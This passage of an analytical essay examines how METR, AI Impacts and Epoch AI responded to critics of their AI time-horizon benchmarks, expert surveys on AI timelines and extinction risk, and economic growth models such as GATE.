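METR published the results in July 2025 in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* It presented the study as filling a gap in its own paper, and Kwa's comment shows that the work had begun before Ho's essay. METR ran almost no new experiments and instead used nine existing benchmarks for which it could find public AI scores and some estimate of how long the tasks take humans. Many had only one overall score per model, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the slope of the success curve. In those cases METR assumed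 the average slope from its own tasks and solved for the horizon that would produce the observed score.

Horizons for software, science questions and mathematics contests were all roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, including OSWorld, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. METR put this domain about two years behind the others, which is consistent with the size of the gap, since six doublings at four months each take two years and lengthen the horizon 64-fold. Using data on Tesla's cars, METR found that self-driving horizons grew much more slowly, doubling about 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months.

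The time horizon measure did not work in some domains. AI models did nearly as well on questions about long videos as on questions about short ones, and the price of a freelance programming job hardly predicted whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. METR advised against basing time horizons on video length or price. A time horizon is meaningful only where longer tasks are reliably harder for AI, so this confirms part of what Marcus and Davis had said.

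Witkin was criticizing this study when he complained in Transformer about guessed human times and training for benchmarks. He also said its tasks were unrealistic in much the same way as METR's own. METR had already conceded most of this. It had written that many of the benchmarks lacked human baselines, that all of them were easy to score and therefore easy to train for, and that people may tend to build benchmarks where progress is about to happen. It had also written that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that hardly appear in any of the benchmarks.

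The self-driving result deserves more attention than either side gave it. It was the only result that did not come from a benchmark, and it showed the slowest growth. Over five years, a horizon that doubles every 20 months grows by a factor of eight, while one that doubles every four months grows by a factor of more than 30,000. Self-driving is the sort of case critics had in mind, but one such case proves little because driving differs from office work in many ways.

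The study still supported METR over anyone who expected exponential growth only in software. A commenter at Transformer made this point about Marcus and urged Witkin to write down predictions that METR or another group could test. Witkin replied that METR's graph should not change anyone's beliefs, and said that writing predictions was worth considering but made no promises.

### The developer trial

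Between February and June 2025, METR tested how AI affected the speed of 16 experienced open-source developers in their own work. The developers supplied 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

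METR ran the trial for its own purposes, and the result surprised it. The best models of the time had horizons of about an hour, and many of the jobs took about that long, so anyone who read the horizon as a measure of usefulness would have expected AI to save a lot of time. The trial therefore gave critics their best evidence yet. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, though. METR's task lengths describe how long a newcomer would take, as its experiment with its own code had shown, and these developers already knew their code well. The trial also tested people working with AI, while the horizon measures AI working alone.

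METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and a larger pool of developers. METR (2026) reported in February that the data were unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if they had to do some of the work without AI. The people who gain most from AI are presumably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured benefit too small. For developers who had also been in the first trial, METR estimated that AI cut working time by 18%, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For new recruits, it estimated a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

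METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. It decided to redesign the study because developers had become unwilling to give up their tools. Critics had no visible part in the decision. The update spread less widely than the original finding. The Birchtree blog post *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower* says the slowdown finding had been "all over the place", but its writer came across the February update only some time later.

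### Passing the tests and passing review

In August 2025 METR tried to explain why an AI with a one-hour horizon had failed to save developers time. *Research Update* (2025) used 18 jobs from two of the projects in the first trial. The jobs had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them alone, and METR graded the results in two ways. It graded them automatically with tests that the original developers had written and the AI could not see. METR staff also read the code and judged whether the project could accept it without substantial further work.

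The AI passed the tests on 38% of attempts, give or take 19 points, which is close to the rate expected from its time horizon for jobs of this length. METR staff then read 15 of its submissions and found none that a project could accept as it stood. Four had passed every test, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix one of these four, about a third of the time the original job took.

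METR concluded that automatic scoring overestimates what AI can do in practice. It presented the study as an attempt to reconcile two of its own findings and cited no outside critic as the reason, but the result was close to what critics had been saying about well-specified tasks. The evidence was thin because METR's staff were not the projects' maintainers, they knew that an AI had written the code, and both projects had unusually strict standards. On LessWrong, a commenter under *METR Research Update* was surprised that it had attracted so little discussion, given how heavily people relied on time horizons when discussing timelines.

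METR repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it.) Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models. All but 31 of these had passed the benchmark's automatic grader. METR also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

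The maintainers approved only 68% of those human changes, which shows how much reviewers vary. METR therefore divided every score by 0.68, so an AI with a raw approval rate of 34% received 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Across all problems, the AI models scored 24 percentage points lower under review than under automatic grading. Some rejected changes broke other code or failed to fix the problem, and others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

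The effect of such a gap on a time horizon can be roughly estimated. In Ho's example, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cut the horizon fourfold. If an AI on a curve with that slope passes the tests 74% of the time at some task length but passes review only 50% of the time, its horizon under review is about a third of its horizon under testing. If horizons double every four months, that is a delay of about six months. This is a serious error for an employer deciding what to hand over to an AI today, but a modest one for a forecaster looking five years ahead, provided the gap stays the same size.

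METR tested this by comparing how fast scores rose under review and under automatic scoring. Scores under review rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5, which METR called only weak evidence of a slower trend. When METR included only the models that had led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a slower trend.

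The AI models had one attempt each, whereas a human developer can revise after a reviewer's comments. METR therefore declined to call the gap a fundamental limit on ability. It told forecasters to treat benchmarks as one piece of evidence among others, advice consistent with its critics' views. METR connects the study to its own slowdown result and treats the subject as part of its research programme. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had already listed the relation between benchmark scores and real-world ability as something to investigate.

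### The November 2026 update

By 2026 most of the task suite had become too easy for the best models. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported results on new, harder tasks. The time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation, these models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

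METR also added work that a program can't mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's article on the results, *The most misunderstood graph in AI just got a major update*. In one task, METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

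The models had still improved at this kind of work. METR rated recent ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can barely meet a minimum standard without anyone wanting to use it. Matt Putz of METR expected trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

This is the closest METR has come to testing the critics' objection directly. The results partly supported both sides, since the exponential trend continued on harder tasks but models were weak where critics had said they would be. METR chose its judgment tasks because they are relevant to automating AI research, its own long-standing concern. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who expects AI to spread gradually like earlier technologies, told MIT Technology Review that the more creative tests were a welcome change. Newsroom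 America reported that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks and that he wanted much more work on the subject.

Other critics were less satisfied. The day after the update, Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared projections from METR's graph with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Naam used models' scores on a general index of AI ability to estimate the horizons METR's method would give them. At an 80% success rate, these estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as Google's. METR did not measure the longer horizons, so some of the gap may come from how Naam converted the scores.

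If the factor of 33 is accurate, it equals about five doublings, so at METR's latest rate real work inside OpenAI would trail the benchmark by a year and a half. That lag would be consistent with Kwa's prediction of a constant factor. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the projections between June and October. Four months is little more than one doubling, which is too short to establish a trend. If the gap keeps widening, though, METR's doubling time will be a poor guide to when AI can do the work its forecasts are about.

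## How has AI Impacts dealt with criticism of its surveys of AI researchers?

AI Impacts asks people about events that may be decades away, so it has few ways of checking their answers, whereas METR can respond to doubts about its graph by running more tests. Most critics of AI Impacts have therefore focused on how the surveys are done. They doubt that respondents are typical of AI researchers, and they point out that small changes in wording move the results by decades. There is also a more technical dispute about how to combine a thousand guesses into one date.

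### The surveys

The first survey, in 2016, went to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the second as a rerun with almost identical questions for authors at the same conferences. It went to a random half of them because AI Impacts was sharing its address list with another survey. About 17% of those contacted took part, a somewhat lower rate than in 2016.

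In 2023 AI Impacts added three conferences and a journal, and wrote to every author it could find. It had addresses for 20,066 of about 21,800 people, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 15% response rate after at least four reminders. The survey took about 15 minutes, and respondents could take $50 or give it to charity.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, settled on $50 only for the final round in 2022. In a comment under her post *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), she guessed that payment had made little difference. In 2023 she and her colleagues tested this by offering $50 to 5% of the addresses and nothing to another 5%. The paid group responded at a much higher rate, so AI Impacts offered the money to everyone.

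AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. The results were still "coming soon" in October 2025, when Grace answered the critics at length in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She described all the surveys as very similar. The 2024 survey added a link where people who declined to take part could say why, but only a handful used it.

### Did the right people answer?

In January 2024, headlines reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* then reported the views of some of the people AI Impacts had invited. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had declined to take part after reading the questions. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had ignored the invitation, as she generally does when strangers email her asking for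 more work. She suspected that the people who do reply are more junior or more eager to be heard, and complained that the list of top venues left out AI ethics conferences. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, objected to the influence of effective altruism on the AI debate, a criticism more of motives than of sampling.

A survey suffers from nonresponse bias if people who reply hold different views from people who don't, and a larger sample does not fix this. The 2022 survey looked vulnerable to this bias, and its samples also looked small. To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts gives most questions to a random fraction of respondents, and in 2022 only 149 people answered one of its two explicit questions about extinction and 162 answered the other. The small samples matter less than they seem to, because chance alone puts a margin of error of about eight percentage points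 on a share measured in a random sample of 162. Nonresponse is the larger concern, because the 162 were a random sample of the people who had agreed to take part, not of the field.

AI Impacts' most visible response was to make the survey bigger. Grace and her colleagues told Scientific American that they had tried to address earlier criticism, especially about low numbers, by contacting more people at more conferences. The additions made almost no difference to the forecasts, as the date by which authors from the new venues gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance was within about three months of the date given by NeurIPS and ICML authors. The ethics conferences were not among the additions, and Grace does not discuss them in the FAQ.

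She does defend the 15% response rate. A 2003 analysis of 199 online surveys found a median rate of 26%, but suggested that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people would get only about 10%. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%. These comparisons show that AI Impacts did a competent job of a difficult task, but not that a 15% response rate is enough.

The better defence is that people knew little about the survey's content when they decided whether to reply. AI Impacts introduced the 2022 questionnaire as "a study of progress in artificial intelligence", and the 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress". Neither description mentioned risk. AI Impacts was already using such wording before the Scientific American article, so it wasn't a concession. A reader of Grace's 2023 post had objected that the logos on the 2022 form would attract people who knew the groups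 they represented, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction. Grace later wrote in the FAQ that she had tried different logos and affiliations in 2022 and seen no systematic effect on response rates, though she called this "not a careful scientific experiment".

People could also look at the questions and leave, as Dietterich did. In 2023, 3,270 people opened the survey and 492 of them answered nothing. Those 492 could have seen at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of the people who answered at least one question, 95% finished. Grace concludes, correctly for 2023, that dropouts could hardly have affected the results.

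The FAQ gives no such figure for 2022, when only 73% finished. That year, 559 of the 738 respondents answered the question about how good or bad the effects of HLMI would be, and 48% of those 559 gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. If everyone who didn't answer would have given less than a 10% chance, the share among all 738 would have been 36%. In 2023, when nearly everyone answered, the share fell to 38%. This drop hints that some unworried people quit the 2022 survey early, but many other things also changed between the two surveys.

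### How much could nonresponse matter?

In the 2023 survey, 47% of respondents who were asked gave at least a 10% chance that advances in AI would lead to human extinction or to an equally lasting and serious loss of human power. But 85% of the invited researchers did not respond. Without assumptions about their views, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7%, if none of them would have given such an answer, to 92%, if all of them would have.

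To get a more useful range, suppose that worried researchers were *k* times as likely to respond as the rest. If *s* is the share of worried people among respondents, the share among everyone invited is

p = s / (s + k(1 − s))

With *s* at 47%, this gives:

| Response rate of worried researchers, relative to the rest | Share of all invited researchers giving at least 10% |
|---|---|
| Two thirds as high | 57% |
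| The same | 47% |
| 1.5 times as high | 37% |
| Twice as high | 31% |
| Three times as high | 23% |

The second-to-last row is true only if about 23% of worried researchers replied, compared with about 11.5% of the others. That twofold difference seems unlikely because the invitation doesn't mention risk. A factor of 1.5 is more plausible, since some demographic differences were about that large.

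AI Impacts measured those differences by looking up 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. It had made a similar comparison in 2016, so the idea predates the 2024 criticism. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, which supports Mitchell's guess about junior people.

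But the senior researchers who did reply had much the same views. Among those with 1,000 or more citations, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, against 58% of all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among researchers with at least 20 years in their field. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were less likely to respond, expected HLMI sooner and gave higher chances of extinction. Correcting for their lower response rate would therefore make the results more alarming. None of this suggests that demographic imbalance explains the headline numbers.

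The comparison can't show whether people of the same age, sex, country and employer differed in opinion according to whether they replied. AI Impacts has no opinions from nonrespondents, apart from 12 people who used the link in 2024. Two of the 12 said one of their motives was to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Grace thinks people like them might make up about 10% of nonrespondents. If so, and if all of them would have given extinction less than a 10% chance, the 47% in the example would fall only to 43%.

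Her strongest argument concerns people who have hardly thought about the subject. A little over 600 respondents in 2023 said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for everyone. A campaign by worried activists to fill in the survey could not have produced that. (One table in the journal paper appears to show that people who had thought a lot were twice as likely as the others to give extremely bad outcomes more than 10%. It contradicts the medians in the next table, and the figures for extremely good and extremely bad outcomes have probably changed places.)

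Still, even a mild response bias could shift the 5% median. On the question about the overall effects of HLMI, 58% of respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more. If they were 1.4 times as likely to respond as other researchers, the true share would be about 50%, and any stronger bias would put the median below 5%. Grace calls it "highly implausible" that strongly motivated researchers caused the headline result, and the evidence supports her, but it doesn't rule out that mildly worried researchers were somewhat more likely to respond. Even after any likely correction for this bias, a substantial minority of AI researchers, probably between a quarter and a half, put the chance of something like extinction at 10% or more.

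Grace accepts that AI Impacts could do more, and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the extra respondents answer differently.

### Tasks, jobs and dates

Every published comparison has shown a gap between the dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL). The 50% date for HLMI, machines doing every task, was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. For FAOL, machines doing every occupation, it was 2138, 2164 and 2116, which made the gap 77, 104 and 69 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* calls the result surprising and says its cause is unknown.

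Several things might explain why respondents gave later dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) than for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before asking the FAOL group about all jobs, it asked them about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had them name a job that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. The January 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* adds two possibilities from interviews AI Impacts held to test its questions. People may think of jobs, but not tasks, as including physical work, and they may answer about when employers will use the machines even though the question says "Think feasibility, not adoption."

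AI Impacts could separate some of these explanations by giving half the FAOL group the instruction about disruption, or by dropping the questions about particular jobs for half of them. Instead, it has kept the wording nearly constant to compare results across years. This is a reasonable tradeoff, and it has let AI Impacts measure the inconsistency three times, but after a decade nobody can say which of the two dates better reflects what AI researchers believe.

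Readers mostly hear about one of the two dates. In her first account of the 2022 results, Grace (2022) gave a single headline date and admitted in the same sentence that it "biasedly" left out the FAOL answers. The 2023 paper puts both dates in its abstract, but people who cite it often drop the later one. In a careful review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues describe the gap but define HLMI as machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That standard is much easier to meet than the survey's, so it makes a 69-year gap look less strange than it is.

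The forecasts also depend on whether AI Impacts asks for years or probabilities. It asks half of its respondents how many years it will take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the other half how likely the milestone is within certain numbers of years. In 2023, the median answer in the first group was that HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. In the second group, the median answer was 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. The pooled forecasts for the two groups were 17 and 34 years. The 2022 survey had a similar split, with forecasts of 29 and 46 years. AI Impacts does not know which way of asking is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight, which produces the often-quoted forecast of 2047.

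### Asking about extinction

Dietterich told Scientific American that many questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He disliked having to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be built. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who regretted taking part, objected that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

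Dietterich's description fits the oldest question, in which respondents suppose that HLMI exists and divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2022 AI Impacts added two questions that don't require this assumption. One is the general question about AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment, and the other is about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In 2023 it added a third, which limits the general question to the next 100 years.

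The newer questions produced slightly higher numbers than the old one, which suggests that the assumption had not been inflating people's fears. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to the worst outcome on the old question, compared with 47% on the general extinction question, 51% on the one about control and 41% on the one about the next century. Van Erven's complaint holds up better, because only the question about control names a cause, and that cause is vague.

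AI Impacts did not add these versions in reply to a named critic. Grace wrote in 2022 that the old question had seemed ambiguous "in retrospect", since "extremely bad" might cover disasters short of extinction. The paper presents the different versions as a way to learn what people are worried about and how much wording matters. In another experiment in 2023, AI Impacts added research on biased AI to the examples of safety research it showed to half of the respondents. Support for safety research hardly changed. AI Impacts doesn't credit critics for this experiment either. The 2023 survey also had new questions about misinformation, inequality and other nearer-term dangers, which half of the respondents saw before any mention of extinction. These questions partly meet van Erven's wish for attention to more urgent problems, but AI Impacts doesn't say in the paper whether complaints like his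 prompted them.

The new questions also produced inconsistent answers. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet in both 2022 and 2023 the median was 10% for the narrower question and 5% for the broader one. Grace called this weird and suggested that it might have happened by chance because different people answered each question. The 2023 figures make that plausible. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them say 10% or more, and 51% did so on the narrower question compared with 47% on the broader one. With groups of this size, a four-point difference could be due to chance. This is a reason to report the shares as well as the medians.

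The Forecasting Research Institute raised another challenge. It found that college graduates gave extinction risks nearly a million times lower when it first showed them examples of rare events, such as the chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". AI researchers who write 5% may also mean something tiny. Grace replies that a person who means one in a million and wants a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. She also notes that many respondents gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain as a clumsy way of writing a tiny number. These are good arguments, but AI Impacts could measure the effect by adding the institute's wording as another version of the question.

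Grace partly conceded over time to criticism about what the answers meant. In 2022 and 2023 she took responses to the new questions as a sign that much of the probability assigned to "extremely bad" outcomes referred to disasters on the scale of extinction. In the FAQ she lists uncertainty about what respondents meant among the survey's most serious weaknesses. Some had written in other kinds of catastrophe, and she thinks literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability. She concedes that calling the result a "risk of extinction", as headlines did in January 2024, can be misleading.

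### Fitting and pooling the answers

Each respondent gives AI Impacts three points for a milestone, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. To combine people who chose different years, AI Impacts needs a probability for every year, so it draws a curve through or near each person's points. It uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves that rise from zero towards 100% and whose shape depends on two numbers. The computer picks the two numbers that minimise

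(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

where each *p* is a probability the person gave, *t* is the number of years that goes with it, and F(t) is the height of the curve at that point. AI Impacts then averages the heights of all the curves in each year. The year in which the average reaches 50% is the date it reports.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, criticised this procedure using the 2023 data. A curve with two adjustable numbers generally can't pass through three points. When it can't, the squared-error rule tends to fit two of them closely and miss the third. One respondent thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the probability at 99.98%. The formula counts this the same as any other error of ten percentage points, even though it nearly eliminates the respondent's one-in-ten doubt. Adamczewski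 judged more than 15% of the fits to be extremely poor, and replaced them with flexible curves that pass through all three points.

The replacement hardly changed the pooled forecast. Most of the original fits had been acceptable, and Adamczewski admits he doesn't fully understand why the bad ones had so little effect.

The choice of average matters more. If three researchers put the chance of a milestone by 2040 at 1%, 5% and 90%, the mean is 32% and the median is 5%. A confident minority can pull up the mean forecast for early dates, but how confident they are doesn't affect the median. The 2023 answers were often this lopsided. On full automation of labour by 2040, a large majority gave very low probabilities and a few people gave high ones. For 2080, the answers fell into two groups, one near 0% and one near 100%.

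Adamczewski used the median and pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, reasoning that the two questions ask the same thing in different ways. He checked 20 articles citing the 2023 survey and found that seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of these gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. He argued that if readers will remember only one number, it should draw on both sets of answers.

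| Forecast from the 2023 data | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (HLMI), original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations (FAOL), original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(The 2110 in the second row comes from Adamczewski's rerun of the original method. The published date is 2116.)

The 26-year shift from 2047 to the combined date of 2073 comes almost entirely from including the people asked about jobs, since Adamczewski found that the choice of method made little difference to the 50% dates when he kept the two questions apart. The later date shouldn't be treated as a correction of the earlier one, because a different weighting would give a different date, and a compromise between two answers that can't both be right may be no closer to the truth than either. Adamczewski had only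 moderate confidence that combining the questions was an improvement, and "very low" confidence that the median was better than the mean.

Adamczewski was most confident in a simpler recommendation, that AI Impacts show how much respondents disagree. AI Impacts had drawn a narrow band around its forecast that showed only the uncertainty about the average respondent's view, and a casual reader could mistake it for the range of expert opinion. In Adamczewski's version, the middle half of respondents put the chance of automating all tasks or jobs by 2048 between 1% and 60%.

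AI Impacts welcomed all this. It published the reanalysis on its own website and recommended it in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* as containing "several improvements". Adamczewski had also replaced the old code with an open version that anyone can use, which AI Impacts planned to adopt for later surveys. The old code was a set of files that someone had to run by hand in an undocumented order.

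Although AI Impacts had accepted the criticism of the 2023 survey on its blog, the journal paper, which is the version scholars will cite, kept the old method when it came out ten months later, in October 2025. It still uses gamma curves and the mean, reports HLMI and FAOL separately, and does not cite Adamczewski. AI Impacts had preregistered its analysis, which is a respectable reason not to change the main result, but the paper could still have included a paragraph on how the alternatives change the dates.

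### Can AI researchers forecast AI?

Better sampling and curves would give a more accurate picture of what AI researchers think, but Dietterich doubts that such a picture is worth much. He told Scientific American that he doesn't believe most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and the survey does not require them to justify their numbers. He would prefer to fund research that assesses each risk and benefit in detail.

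Grace and her co-authors largely agree that their respondents lack forecasting skill. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes them as experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and cites evidence that specialists often predict badly in their own subjects. Grace and her co-authors also argue that respondents disagree so widely that most of them must be wrong, and that even the average is a poor guide when trivial changes of wording move the answer by decades. They defend the survey on the grounds that averages of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate, and that people who know the technology are still among the best placed to guess.

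In the FAQ, Grace also defends the survey on grounds that depend less on its accuracy. She says people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the survey shows this is false whether or not the worried researchers are good forecasters. She adds that governments rely on some guess about the future whether they regulate a technology or leave it alone, so the choice is between stated and unstated guesses. She would treat the numbers as rough estimates and a reason to commission the kind of detailed analysis Dietterich wants.

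The first of these arguments is sound, but it supports only the questions about risk. The dates can be defended only by their accuracy, and their record is not encouraging. Between mid-2022 and late 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years closer and the date for FAOL 48 years closer. The larger pool of venues can't explain this, since researchers from the old and new venues gave similar answers. Over the same period the dates for 32 specific tasks moved closer by an average of only one year, so events had changed researchers' feelings about AI in general far more than their expectations of what it would do.

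Respondents to the 2023 survey put AI's solution of a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 panel disagreed widely about a similar milestone. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it no more than 30%.

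## Did economists' objections change how Epoch AI models the future?

Even if AI could do most jobs by some date, that wouldn't tell us what happens to the economy. Forecasts built on computing power, like Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, mainly estimate when developers will have enough of it to train such an AI. Economists object that the tasks AI can't do will hold back the rest, that chips and data centres are expensive and slow to build, and that firms adopt new tools slowly. (Slow adoption is central to the normal-technology view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.)

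*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026), whose sources include Epoch and the economist Daron Acemoglu, found published forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth ranging from 0.1% to 30%. Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years, or under 0.2% a year, according to Potlogea and Ho (2025) in the Epoch newsletter *AI and explosive growth redux*. Explosive growth of 30% a year would multiply world output almost 14-fold over the same period.

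AI could be useful and still produce a figure as low as Acemoglu's. If AI took over 5% of the economy's work within ten years and did it a quarter more cheaply, the saving would be 1.25% of output. Explosive growth requires AI to take over much more of the work, without the remaining work holding back the rest of the economy.

### The bottleneck argument

Suppose the economy has two equally important groups of tasks, A and B, and AI can do only those in A. How much this helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one group can make up for less of the other. With an elasticity of 0.5, total output is

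Y = 1 / (½/A + ½/B)

A and B both start at 1, so Y is also 1. If AI makes A ten times as large, Y rises only to 1.82. As A grows without limit, the first fraction shrinks toward zero and Y approaches 2, so unlimited output in half the economy only doubles the total.

Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol. As A becomes cheap, spending shifts to B. By the time A has grown tenfold, B's share of income has risen from 50% to 91%. American farming has followed a similar course to A, and after two centuries of mechanisation it makes up only 1–2% of GDP.

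The calculation holds all of B's inputs fixed, including its workers, equipment and methods. If all the labour and capital that AI displaced from A moved to B and worked equally well there, B would double and total output would reach 4. If half of it moved, output would reach 3. People could also invest some of their higher income in new equipment for B, which would raise the ceiling further. If the elasticity is above 1, there is no ceiling, because enough of A can make up for any shortage of B.

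Matthew Barnett argued for a high elasticity in Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work*, a newsletter essay from early 2025. He used GPT-4o to classify American job tasks and found that people could do about 34% of them remotely. He assumed that AI multiplied the labour available for those tasks by 100 to 1,000, and that half of the displaced workers moved to in-person tasks. Under these assumptions, GDP roughly doubled with an elasticity of 0.5 and grew more than tenfold with an elasticity of 10. Barnett thought the second case more likely, partly because American GDP fell by only 9.2% when about a third of workers switched to remote work in 2020.

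*Comment on Barnett (2025)*, posted on the EA Forum that March, disputed both the evidence and how Barnett used it. It argued that the jobs that went remote in 2020 were the ones best suited to it, so they are weak evidence about other jobs, and that government stimulus was propping up output at the time. Its more fundamental objection was that an elasticity measured from small changes may not hold for a thousandfold one. The critic gave an example with two industries, accounting and bricklaying, each of which needs some remote and some in-person work. Customers can easily switch from bricklaying to accounting, so at first the economy seems very flexible, with an elasticity of about 10. Once they have switched, the in-person part of accounting becomes the bottleneck, and output stops growing at about 2.3 times its original level.

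The example proves only that such a collapse is possible, since the critic chose the numbers to produce it. It is still a serious problem for Barnett's argument, because no historical data cover a change anywhere near a thousandfold. The critic also found an error in how Barnett had set up his graphs, and Barnett quickly produced new ones. He was also adding the movement of displaced workers, though it isn't clear who suggested it. Under the lower elasticity, GDP in his formula rises by about 50% if no displaced workers move and about 90% if half of them do. The essay still concludes that a tenfold expansion is probable.

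### How GATE works

The same month, Epoch released a much more ambitious model, GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous). Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes an attempt to bring economists and AI researchers into one debate. The model runs in a four-step loop.

Each year the simulated economy spends money on AI chips and on research into better chips and software. The model multiplies raw computing power by software efficiency to get "effective compute". Costs climb steeply if chip production expands too fast, research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, and waste heat limits how much computation the planet can support.

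In the model, some of the effective compute goes into training. Once this training compute passes a threshold, each tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks, until AI can do all of them at about 10^36.5 operations. The rest runs "digital workers". Matching one person for a year takes 10^15 operations on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest. The model starts in 2025 with 10^28 operations a year for running AI, which would match only about 10,000 people on the hardest tasks.

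*Output.* Human and digital workers together perform a quantity Tᵢ of each task i. The model combines the tasks into a single labour input T, and combines that with ordinary capital K and a constant A for the general level of technology:

T = (∫ Tᵢ^ρ di)^(1/ρ)

Y = A · T^0.65 · K^0.35

The parameter ρ sets the strength of the bottlenecks. It is always negative in GATE, and the default of −0.65 corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6, close to the 0.5 in the example above.

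In the reinvestment step, an imaginary planner divides output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI to give people the best stream of consumption over time. By default, the planner knows exactly how automation will unfold. More output pays for more computing power, and the loop repeats.

GATE's economics is much more detailed than that of Cotra's model, but the 10^36.5 figure comes from Cotra's report, so GATE is also sensitive to a single biological estimate. Epoch lets users set the figure anywhere from 10^33 to 10^41.

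### What came out of it

Epoch AI's launch announcement, *GATE* (2025), gave growth rates of 2 to 20 times the recent 3% a year during the period of automation. In June, Andrei Potlogea, a University of Edinburgh economist who worked on the model, and Anson Ho of Epoch reported in their newsletter that growth could pass 20% a year with about 30% of tasks automated, and that growth above 30% required automating 50 to 70% of tasks.

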